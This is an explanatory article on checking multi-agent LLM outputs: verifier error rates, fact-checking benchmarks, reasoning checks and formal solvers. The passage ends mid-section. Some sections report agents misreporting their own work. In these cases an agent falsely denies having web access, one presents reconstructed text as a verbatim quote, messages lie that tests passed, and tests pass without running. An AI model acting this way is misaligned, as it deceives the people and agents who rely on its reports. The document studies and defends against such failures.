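# Checking the output of multi-agent LLM systems: factual accuracy, logical consistency, answer quality, and what these checks miss

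## How agents pass work to one another, and what a check does

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An agent is an LLM that acts over several steps instead of answering once. It has a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a search engine or a code runner. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model decides what to do next and which tool to use, from "workflows", in which a programmer has set the steps beforehand. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on one task and pass messages or documents to one another.

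Developers split tasks this way mostly because some tasks are too broad for one agent. In June 2025 Anthropic described a request to find every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500 index. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A lead agent that divided the search among subagents found the names. Organisation still makes a large difference with models much stronger than those of 2025. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark called ArXivMath. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation, in which a team checks each promising answer, solved 78%. The gain from 57% to 78% is only about five problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

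### Plans, executors and handoffs

The planner, which some papers call the orchestrator or manager, is the agent that splits the task and assigns the pieces. An executor is an agent that carries out one piece. Anthropic recommends this arrangement when the subtasks can't be predicted, as in a code change where the number of files to edit depends on the request.

A plan is usually a directed acyclic graph. Each subtask is a point, and an arrow runs from one subtask to another when the second needs the output of the first. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to where it began. The survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) explains that plans exclude loops because a plan with a loop might never finish.

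*Uno-Orchestra* (2026) describes a system that routes the subtasks of a plan to models. Each subtask is numbered higher than the subtasks it depends on, which rules out loops. The system first sends out, in parallel, all subtasks that don't depend on others. When their outputs come back, it sends out the subtasks that needed them, and repeats this until none remain. A simple chain is the case where each subtask depends on the one before it, so each agent works from what the previous agent wrote.

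Executors receive varying amounts of information, often very little. In the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the plan records a description, an assigned worker, a list of dependencies, a status and a result for each subtask, but the call that starts the worker passes it only the description. Some designers withhold the user's original request from executors to keep each job small. An executor that misunderstands its instruction then has nothing to check its interpretation against.

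Some systems do not fix a graph first. Rijo (2026), in *Agent team*, describes groups whose members pick tasks from a shared list and message one another directly, usually with one agent in the lead. The order of work is looser, but one agent still builds on what another has written.

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Software developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, uses it to mean delegation, as when a customer-support agent transfers a case to a refund agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this transfer of control with a manager that calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply. The wider sense is more useful for discussing checks, because information passes between agents and can be lost under both arrangements.

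Agents can send each other structured text with named fields (commonly JSON), ordinary prose, or a mixture. A program can detect an empty field but can't easily detect a caveat missing from a paragraph. The designer also chooses whether the receiver must confirm that it got the message. OpenAI's handoffs can carry a filtered history, which shows the receiver less than the sender saw. A run's trace is the complete record of its messages, tool calls and intermediate outputs.

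### The claim about what checks miss

Builders of these systems have put checks between steps from early on. One of Anthropic's examples is a chain that writes an outline, checks it against certain criteria, and only then writes the document. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the checks in common use are too narrow because they typically cover only factual accuracy, logical consistency or the quality of the final answer. Agents can also produce nothing at all, produce output in a format that the next agent cannot use, or produce something that looks reasonable but is not what the planner or a later agent expected.

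Their example is a pipeline that summarises documents. One agent, a "section extractor", might return raw text where the next step needs JSON, or it might read the instruction "summarize key claim" as "summarize all paragraphs". In the second case, the summary may be accurate, consistent and good in the eyes of a reader who saw it alone, but it is not the summary that was requested, and the next agent will work from that mistake. The authors conclude that "existing verification rarely captures such interpretation or handoff failures."

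In an interpretation failure, an agent does a different task from the one its instruction meant, though it may do that task correctly. In a handoff failure, a message leaves out, changes or weakens something the receiving agent needs, or the message includes it but the receiving agent ignores it.

Xu and colleagues give little evidence for "rarely" as a statement about frequency. They cite two earlier works, one of which they describe as showing that language models struggle to verify their own reasoning and plans. That finding is about unreliable checkers, not checkers that look for the wrong fault. Their table of verifier errors is sorted by dataset, not by kind of failure. Their claim is plausible as an argument about what the usual checks examine, but it needs other evidence to show how often failures slip through. In VeriMAP, the system they propose as a remedy, the planner writes acceptance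 criteria for each subtask before the work is done, and an output must meet those criteria before it moves on.

### A verifier as a classifier

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an output. It can be a program, a scoring model trained for the purpose, or a language model, usually called an LLM judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 or 0. A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Many papers, including the conference version of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), call these errors false positives and false negatives.

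Three numbers determine how far to trust an accepted output. Let p be the share of outputs that are right before any check, t the rate at which the verifier accepts right ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

share of accepted outputs that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If 600 of 1,000 outputs are right (p = 0.6) and the verifier accepts 95% of those (t = 0.95), it accepts 570 right outputs. If it also accepts 40% of the 400 wrong ones (f = 0.4), that adds 160, so 570 of the 730 accepted outputs are right, or 78%. If it accepts only 10% of the wrong ones (f = 0.1), that adds 40, and the share rises to 93%.

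Published error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, reports an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also reports a trained scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in the AceMath test were deliberate corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of error rates, with p still at 0.6.

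| Verifier | t | f | Accepted, of 100 outputs | Right, among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, loose | 0.95 | 0.40 | 73 | 78% |
| Illustration, strict | 0.95 | 0.10 | 61 | 93% |
| LLM verifier on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 64 | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 37 | 98% |

Nearly all the answers the scoring model accepts are correct, but it also rejects a large share of the correct ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much time and compute a retry takes. Lu and colleagues study the case where the solver retries until the verifier accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the share given by the formula. They call the amount by which it exceeds p the verifier gain, which is 18 points for the loose verifier above and 33 for the strict one. They tested this on 144 pairings of solver and verifier with up to ten attempts per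 problem, and the predicted gain tracked the actual gain more closely at ten attempts than at three.

When current models write programs to check work, rather than judging it themselves, the programs seem to err towards strictness. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that verify the work of agents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of right ones. A low rate of false acceptances doesn't show that a verifier is good, because one that rejects everything would have no false acceptances. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks let through none of the benchmark's attacks but accepted only 23% of the right solutions.

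A verifier's f depends on which model's work it checks. Lu and colleagues found that the more a verifier's own solutions resemble the solver's, the more often it accepts the solver's mistakes. f should therefore be higher when one model is both executor and verifier than when the same verifier checks a different model's work.

The base rate p matters as much as the verifier. If a task is so hard that only 20% of outputs are right, 70% of the outputs accepted by the strict verifier from the table are right, down from 93%. The same arithmetic applies to rejections. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented citations, estimates that if about 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent verifier it tested are correct. The rest fall on real citations, and someone has to check each one.

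### What an output can be compared with

A verifier has to compare the output with something, and the choice of what to compare it with determines which errors the verifier can detect. This choice is missing from the formula, which is written as if "right" were already defined.

There are three usual kinds of check. The first compares the output with a source document, a database or a search result to see whether its statements are true. The second examines the output alone to see whether the steps follow and the parts agree. The third compares the output with a standard for the whole task, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a list of qualities that a good answer has. These checks are often combined. For example, Lu and colleagues prompt their verifiers to assess whether the answer is factually accurate, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the answer fully addresses the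 question.

That last question also largely covers misreadings when a single agent answers the user directly. But in a multi-agent system, the planner writes the executor's instruction, which is a different text from the user's question. So a verifier can also compare an output with the instruction the agent received, or with the needs of the agent that will use it next.

One existing approach, which Xu and colleagues compare with their own, uses a general-purpose LLM verifier to check output against the subtask instruction. In the summarising example, the verifier reads the same three words as the executor and may misread them in the same way. The instruction may also leave out what the next agent needs, unless the planner included it.

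The value of f is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of wrong outputs come from misreadings or lossy messages, which the check always passes, and that it passes 10% of the rest. Then f is 0.325, and with p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, 81% of accepted outputs are right, compared with 93% if f were 0.1. Even if the check caught all the other errors, that share would rise only to 85%. The effect in practice depends on how common misreadings and lossy messages are.

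### A constructed example

In an invented example, a user asks how much a company's European revenue grew in fiscal 2025 and wants only audited figures. The company's fiscal year differs from the calendar year. European revenue rose 12%, from €75 million in fiscal 2024 to €84 million in fiscal 2025. By calendar year, it rose 15%, from €80 million in 2024 to €92 million in 2025. The planner asks a retrieval agent to find the two figures and pass on a short summary. A writing agent then uses the summary to calculate the growth rate and answer the user.

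In case A, the retrieval agent reads "fiscal" as "calendar". It looks up the calendar-year figures, €80 million and €92 million, and copies both correctly. The writing agent then reports growth of 15%.

In case B, the retrieval agent finds the right figures, €75 million and €84 million, and records in its notes that one is unaudited, but leaves this out of the summary it passes on. The writing agent then reports 12% growth as based on audited figures, when it should have told the user that one audited figure was missing.

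## Checking whether statements are true

In both invented cases the retrieval agent copied its figures correctly, so a check of its statements might find nothing wrong. The result depends partly on which of three properties the checker means by factual accuracy. A statement is true if it describes the world correctly. It is supported if a given source backs it. An agent's account of its own work is honest if the agent did what it reports, such as running the tests, opening the page or getting a manager's approval.

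Whether a statement is true, whether a source supports it, and whether the agent used that source are separate questions, and their answers can easily differ. If a company's annual report misprints €84 million as €48 million, an answer of €48 million matches the report but is false. If an agent recalls the right figure from its training and cites a report it never opened, the figure is true and the report supports it, but the citation wrongly implies that the agent read the report.

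Many automated checks measure only whether a source supports a claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, chose this measure deliberately because sources can conflict, and they judge claims against whichever source the user trusts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that citation checks skip every claim without a citation. The judge prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) requires two labels per claim, one for whether the cited passages support it and one for whether all the available evidence does.

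Neither label covers whether an agent reports its own work honestly. An encyclopedia or search engine can't be used to confirm that an agent ran a test suite, so checking that claim requires a record of the run.

### Splitting a text into claims

Suppose the writing agent in case B answers: "European revenue rose 12% to €84 million in fiscal 2025, according to audited accounts." A claim-level checker, usually a language model, first splits this into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each. Here the claims are that revenue rose 12%, that it reached €84 million, and that the figures come from audited accounts. The checker then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so "it reached €84 million" becomes "the company's European revenue reached €84 million in fiscal 2025". Next it retrieves evidence for each claim, from a fixed source or a search engine, and labels the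 claim as supported or not. Finally, it combines the labels into a score.

The splitting matters because single sentences often mix right and wrong. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in an average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported ones. For a response y, a set A of its atomic facts and a source C, their score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

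A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the share of facts in a response that the source supports, over the prompts the model answers. On biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source, human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Equal weighting suits a business report badly because the one decisive figure counts no more than the location of the company's head office.

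FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs repeated Google searches for each claim and adds a measure of recall. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopts the resulting formula, called F1@K. If a response has n claims, S of them supported, then

P = S / n

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

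K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 at K = 7. Those figures would fit a response with six supported claims out of 14, which has a precision of 6/14 and a recall of 6/7.

*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain. Recall in this sense measures only whether a response contains enough supported claims, so a response can reach R = 1 without including the fact its reader needed.

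### Checking reports by research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 such reports and ran several checkers on 621 of them. SAFE and VeriScore judge each claim from search snippets. FIRE keeps searching until it reaches a confident verdict. The team also turned GPT-Researcher, a research agent, into a checker. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for a claim's context, summarises the documents it finds, and then runs follow-up queries for details the summaries omit.

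In the table, t is again the rate at which a checker accepts correct claims, which here means supported ones, and f is the rate at which it accepts unsupported claims. The values of f are approximations calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Model | Accuracy | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37% | 23% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 41% | 20% |
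| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 99% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 20% |

The snippet-based checkers often reject a claim when their search fails to settle it. GPT-Researcher instead accepts claims when the pages it finds are merely on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval is much better than either, but even with GPT-5 it accepts about one in five unsupported claims.

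The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because experts settled the benchmark's labels by auditing the verdicts of three earlier checkers, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. The audits did improve the labels. On hidden claims with known answers, specialists working alone in their own fields were right 60.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% after three rounds of auditing.

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a checker to 900 reports from nine commercial systems of 2025, covering statements with and without citations. The share of statements it labelled right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus. Most of the rest had too little evidence to judge either way. An average Gemini report had 87 checkable statements, of which the checker labelled four wrong and 16 unverifiable. The checker agreed with human experts on 73% of a sample of 80 statements.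 An expert reviewed 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and judged the checker right in 70% of them.

Checking a claim thoroughly with DeepFact-Eval and GPT-4.1 cost $1.16, so checking a report with 87 statements would cost about $100. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

An easier check is to test only whether the citations work, but working citations are weak evidence that the claims are accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently produced working links to relevant pages. Models from every provider were weakest at making accurate claims, and their accuracy fell as they searched more.

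*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces which agent in a multi-agent research system introduces each error. It compares each sampled sentence with the inputs of the agent that wrote it, not with the original sources. A sentence fails if those inputs don't support it or if it lacks citations that it should have carried over. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 70.8% of sentences failed for the agent that writes research notes and 30.9% for the orchestrator, which assembles the report. The failure rate was 3.8% for snippets that the search agent copied from single documents.

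Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors. GPT-5 mini assigned the labels, and it matched human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The method also assumes that each agent's inputs are faithful to the sources, so it doesn't flag an agent that builds correctly on another agent's mistake.

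*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and then to the source passage, and also checks whether the source is reliable.

### What agents do with each other's claims

These checkers all work from outside the exchange between agents. The receiving agent could also check what it receives, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026), a study led by Salesforce, suggests that it won't do so unprompted. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal drafting, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

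Each agent ran in its own container, with private documents, tools and credentials, and acted for its own principal, the person or organisation whose interests it served. In some scenarios the principals shared a goal, and in others they were buyer and seller. Agents could communicate with one another only by sending messages through a relay, and no agent could complete the task alone.

The team scored runs at three layers:

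- L0 is the record of what happened in each container, such as tool calls, their results and changes to files.
- L1 is whether the final document or database entry is correct.
- L2 is how each agent behaved in its messages, for example whether it disclosed secrets or made things up.

A run can do well at one layer and badly at another. In one dispute over a service failure, the client and vendor filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten L1 checks, although the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding. With L0, the team could check whether agents were honest about their work by comparing a message such as "I have no access" with what the container had recorded.

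No agent in any trace went back to a document or source to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, the only agent with web access told the others that it had none. Its built-in browser had failed, and it never tried a command-line request. The team scored zero. Unchecked claims are often true, however, and in another run a coordinator submitted a correct answer based on news outlets its peers had quoted, without opening any of them.

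The agents did sometimes check statements, by re-running a calculation or noticing that a claim conflicted with a document they held. After a peer challenged it, one agent admitted that it had presented reconstructed text as a verbatim quotation and cited an address that its search had not returned. But noticing a conflict often did not change what the agents did. An escrow agent saw that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers for a parcel, but still accepted the seller's false statement about the destination and held the buyer's money instead of refunding it.

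The study's design also explains part of the result, because many of the sources were in containers that the receiver could not open, so it could not have fetched them itself. Analysis agents did much of the tagging, and people verified the consequential cases. The study shows which failures occur, not how often. Still, a complete absence across 2,500 runs is hard to explain by missed tags alone.

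Agents did run checks when a scenario's rules required them. In a software handoff, one agent had to run a numerical comparison on a file before release. It rejected the file when the numbers differed and approved it only once the numbers in later versions matched. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that, without a required check like this one, a system is only as reliable as its least reliable agent.

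### Evidence that the sender cannot write

Ghosh (2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind in *PCM* (proof-carrying messages). An agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which holds the cryptographic keys and keeps an append-only log that the agent cannot write to. Important calls run in an executor, which is also outside the agent's control and reports the result directly to the signer. When the agent later makes a claim to another agent, such as "the refund tests passed", it attaches the log records that support it.

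The receiver has to check that the records come from the log. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes. It then hashes these strings in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains for the whole log, and signs that hash. To show that a record belongs to the log, the sender supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level of pairing, about 20 hashes for a log of a million records. The receiver uses these to recompute the top hash and compares it with the signed one. The check takes about a millisecond, and the receiver doesn't have to contact anyone.

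The protocol marks a claim as proven if a record from a party other than the agent establishes it, unproven if it has no evidence or only the agent's own report, and failed if it is malformed or the evidence doesn't support it. It handles only four types of claim: a test command succeeded, a named person approved a call, the agent reached a certain internet host, or the agent wrote a certain file.

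Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, including 712 lies. It accepted 10 lies, missing its target of zero, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Plain Agent2Agent, a standard protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Several of those six confirm who sent a message, but this doesn't help when the sender is lying. PCM also failed two of 78 honest claims because the website involved returned a "not found" error. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the set of lies, so other kinds of lies might get through more often.

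All 10 accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In five, the tests had passed but then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version.

A proven claim establishes only that an event happened. The result may no longer hold, and other events may have happened that the records omit, since the sender chooses which records to attach. The event also may not mean what the receiver supposes. For example, a test command can succeed without running any tests if the agent adds the right option. In an early version of PCM, a receiver could accept a $50 refund based on an approval for $5. The benchmark exposed the problem, and Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request. The proof also depends on the signer, because anyone who controls it can forge every record.

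PCM is less useful for checking facts about the world. A record that an agent reached a company's website doesn't show what the page contained or whether the agent reported it correctly.

### True statements that still fail the task

Case A is a true statement that answers a different question. FActScore partly guards against such statements, because its annotators could label a fact "irrelevant", and the published percentages show that irrelevant facts count against the score. But the label was only for facts clearly unrelated to the prompt, so it would not apply to Case A, where calendar-year revenue is plainly related to a question about revenue.

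The result in case A depends on the step that makes each claim stand alone. Suppose the retrieval agent writes "European revenue in 2025 was €92 million". The checker has to decide whether 2025 means the calendar year or the fiscal year. If it takes the context from the agent's notes, it fills in "calendar" and finds support. If it takes the context from the user's question, it fills in "fiscal" and finds a contradiction, because the fiscal figure is €84 million.

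The same applies to the final answer. A checker with the company's accounts can reject "revenue grew 15% in fiscal 2025", which is false, but not "revenue grew 15% in calendar 2025", which is true. A factual check can therefore catch a misreading if the output repeats the terms of the request or the checker supplies them.

In Case B, the retrieval agent leaves out a note. Its summary contains two correct figures and nothing false, so a checker that extracts and verifies claims would miss the omission. The error is easier to detect in the final answer, which presents the growth rate as based on audited figures. A checker that compares this claim with the accounts would reject it. The method of Hirsch and colleagues should also flag it, because nothing in the writing agent's inputs supports the word "audited", but it would assign the error to the writing agent even though the retrieval agent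 left out the note. If the answer gives 12% without mentioning audits, every claim in it passes.

A missing condition is easier to catch when leaving it out makes the sentence too broad. "The drug works" overstates the result of a trial that included only adults, so *CompareDR* prompts the judge to preserve conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications. Current agents overstate a great deal. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. For each conclusion, one agent collects supporting evidence from those documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means it is materially misleading.

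On one of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more. A yes-or-no check against citations can pass such conclusions because the sources support part of each one.

The missing "unaudited" in case B is harder to catch, because the statement that European revenue was €84 million is true whether or not anyone had audited the figure. The audit status affects what the user can do with the number, but comparing the statement with the world or with a source won't show that this matters to the user.

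### Scoring relevance and completeness

A checker can also score relevance and completeness, and some already do. *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats factuality and coverage as complementary and scores coverage against the content expected for each query.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a reference automatically. They retrieve documents for a query, split them into facts, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum as the fact's importance. Then

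weighted recall = (total importance of the facts covered) / (total importance of all reference facts)

The small and older models tested sometimes had much lower recall than precision. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and an unweighted recall of 7.2%. On another set, its recall was higher than its precision, so how incomplete the answers are depends heavily on the task.

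The omission in case B can lower this score, but the size of the drop depends on the query. Suppose relevance and salience count equally, the two revenue figures each have an importance of 1, and the audit note has a rescaled salience of 0.5. A checker that starts from the user's request for audited figures would rate the note as fully relevant, giving it an importance of 0.75. The summary would then cover 2 of the 2.75 total importance, or 73%. A checker that starts from the planner's instruction to find two figures might rate the note as irrelevant, which would lower its importance to 0.25 and raise the summary's score to 89%. Jafari and colleagues also allow a cutoff that drops unimportant facts from the reference, and if it removed the note, the summary would score 100%.

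Even the 73% is an average. It doesn't show that the missing item was the one that should have changed the answer.

A completeness score is more reliable when someone has listed the required facts beforehand. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies this setting. The input contains every claim that the response must include, so K is the number of those claims. Messages between agents rarely come with such a list. A checker could treat everything in the sender's notes as required, but then a summary could leave nothing out. Someone has to decide which notes matter, which requires knowing what the next agent will use them for.

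## Checking whether the reasoning is consistent

A checker that has no source document and no list of required facts can still check an output's reasoning. A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true at once. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "Revenue rose from €80 million to €92 million, so it rose 15%" is valid whatever the company earned, but it is sound only if both figures are right.

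Checks on language models usually blend consistency with validity. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) defines consistency as reasoning that follows a logical structure without jumps, gaps or inconsistencies. It pairs consistency with completeness, which means the solution addresses every part of the question and reaches a clear result. The verifier tests for both before it runs any tools. These tests use few resources because they need no outside evidence, but for the same reason they can't establish that a premise is true.

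### Why a misread premise passes

In case A, the retrieval agent reads "fiscal" as "calendar". Written out in full, the reasoning behind the final answer is:

1. The company's fiscal years are the same as calendar years.
2. European revenue was €80 million in calendar 2024 and €92 million in calendar 2025.
3. So it was €80 million in fiscal 2024 and €92 million in fiscal 2025 (from 1 and 2).
4. So it grew by (92 − 80) / 80 = 15% in fiscal 2025 (from 3).

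Lines 3 and 4 follow from the lines before them, so the argument is valid. The four lines are consistent if they can all be true together, as they would be for a company whose fiscal year runs from January to December. Line 1 is false of the company in the example, so the argument is unsound.

If an agent reasons correctly from a misreading that doesn't contradict itself, its work contains no inconsistency for a check to find. Suppose the premises P can all be true together and the conclusion C follows from them. Every situation that makes P true also makes C true, so P and C are consistent.

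Agents rarely write down an assumption like line 1. Without it, a strict checker could object that line 4 doesn't follow from line 2. But the agent could then add line 1, and the argument would pass.

### Checking one step at a time

The simplest way to check reasoning is to ask a language model whether a solution is correct. This worked badly with early models. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of wrong solutions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and all of them on the harder MATH set. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, proposed checking each step separately, by having the model redo the step and compare the results. Each step goes through four stages, and each stage is a separate call to the model:

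1. Target extraction: the model reads the question and the solution up to and including this step, and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. Information collection: the model picks out the parts of the question and the earlier steps that this step relies on.
3. Regeneration: the model carries out the target using only that information, without seeing the original step.
4. Comparison: the model decides whether the new result supports the original step, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

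In one of their examples, a solution correctly reaches the equation 6x = x² + y² but then completes the square incorrectly, giving (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, a circle of radius 3/2. Regenerating the step from the equation gives a circle of radius 3 centred on (3, 0). The step fails the check because the two results conflict.

SelfCheck then combines the step results into one confidence score. If c steps met a contradiction and u steps got the verdict "not directly related", the score is

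w = 2 / (1 + exp(c + 0.3u))

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One unrelated result lowers the score to 0.85, one contradiction to 0.54 and two contradictions to 0.24. The score doesn't depend on how many steps passed, because having more steps doesn't make a solution more trustworthy.

On 100 questions from MathQA, another mathematics set, SelfCheck with GPT-3.5 had a verification accuracy of 66.7%. This is the average of the rates at which it accepted right solutions and rejected wrong ones, so guessing would give 50%. Asking about the whole solution at once gave 55.0%. Miao and colleagues used SelfCheck's scores to choose between two solutions to each question, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.2% to 64.6% on MathQA and from 35.8% to 38.0% on MATH.

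Miao and colleagues check each step on the assumption that everything before it, including the question, is correct. For an executor, the question is the planner's instruction, so the instruction is assumed to be correct. If several agents contribute steps, one agent's mistake is also treated as correct when the next step is checked.

The first stage also causes a problem because it takes the target from what the step does, not from what it should have done. If the retrieval agent misreads "fiscal" as "calendar" and writes "look up revenue for calendar 2025", that becomes the target. The regenerated step then looks up the same figure and supports the original. The check could catch the misreading only if the second stage kept the word "fiscal" and this changed the regenerated result.

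### Agreement between repeated samples

A simpler method, called majority voting or self-consistency, is to run the same prompt several times and take the most common final answer. Like SelfCheck, it uses agreement between separate attempts as a sign of correctness, but it compares only the final answers, so it can't show which step went wrong.

Voting helps on mathematics. In tests by Han and colleagues, voting over ten samples per question raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH from 69.4% to 73.5%. Their verifier solves the problem again with tools such as a Python interpreter, and the solver retries until the verifier accepts an answer. With GPT-4o in both roles, this method reached 74.0% with an average of 1.5 samples per question. When the stronger o3-mini was the solver and GPT-4o was still the verifier, the method reached 88.3%, compared with 91.1% for voting.

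Voting works when correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Samples that misread an instruction may also agree, because they all start from the same ambiguous words. Suppose a model reads "fiscal" as "calendar" in 70% of independent samples and makes no other mistakes. A majority vote over five samples then returns the misreading 84% of the time. If the misreading occurs in only 30% of samples, the vote returns it 16% of the time. Voting therefore favours the model's most common reading, whether or not it is the intended one. A close vote could indicate that the instruction is ambiguous, but this information is lost if only the winning answer is kept.

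### Giving the problem to a solver

Formal checking replaces the model's judgement with a proof. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes variables and a list of logical and arithmetic constraints on them. For the kind of problems described here, given enough time, it either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, used this approach to plan trips. A language model, guided by three human-written examples, first turns the user's request into steps for setting up the problem. It then turns each step into code that looks up flights, hotels and attractions and adds constraints. The solver searches for a plan, and the model puts the result into ordinary language.

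A small version shows the method. A five-day trip to two cities needs three journeys: out, between the cities and home. Let t₀, t₁ and t₂ be the days of those journeys, counting the first day as 0. The code in the paper amounts to

t₀ = 0

t₂ = 4

t₀ < t₁ < t₂

The solver can set t₁ to 1, 2 or 3. Now suppose the user also wants at least three nights in each city:

t₁ − t₀ ≥ 3

t₂ − t₁ ≥ 3

Adding these two lines gives t₂ − t₀ ≥ 6, but the first two constraints fix the difference at 4, so no plan exists. The solver can report the conflicting constraints, called an unsatisfiable core. Here the core is the two fixed dates and the two minimum stays. The language model can use this core to suggest a longer trip or shorter stays. If the user accepts two nights in each city, the only solution is t₁ = 2.

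The solver can use the same constraints to check a plan that an agent has already written. A plan with t₁ = 1 would fail the two-night rule. But the proof covers only the constraints in the code, so if the model omits that rule from the translation, t₁ = 1 passes and the user gets one night in the first city.

The system with Claude 3 Opus produced a plan that met all the requirements for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests in TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips within the United States. On the smaller validation set, it scored 93.3%, while o1-preview alone scored 10.0%. Both models date from 2024, so the 10.0% is weak evidence of what a current model could do alone.

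The system with Claude 3 Opus delivered a plan for 95.4% of the test requests, but about 15 of the 1,000 requests received a plan that broke at least one requirement. The solver can't return a plan that violates the constraints it is given, so those errors must have come from the surrounding steps, such as the translation into code.

Hao and colleagues also tested the system on 39 requests that were impossible as stated. The system suggested changes, which simulated users accepted or refused, and it reached a feasible plan within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases. Without the solver, the model succeeded in 25.2% of cases.

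### When the translation is wrong

Using a formal language doesn't guarantee a formal check. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks plans for household robots before the robot acts. A language model translates the task into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. F(a) means a happens eventually, G(a) means a always holds, and "a U b" means a holds until b becomes true. A program then checks the formula's syntax.

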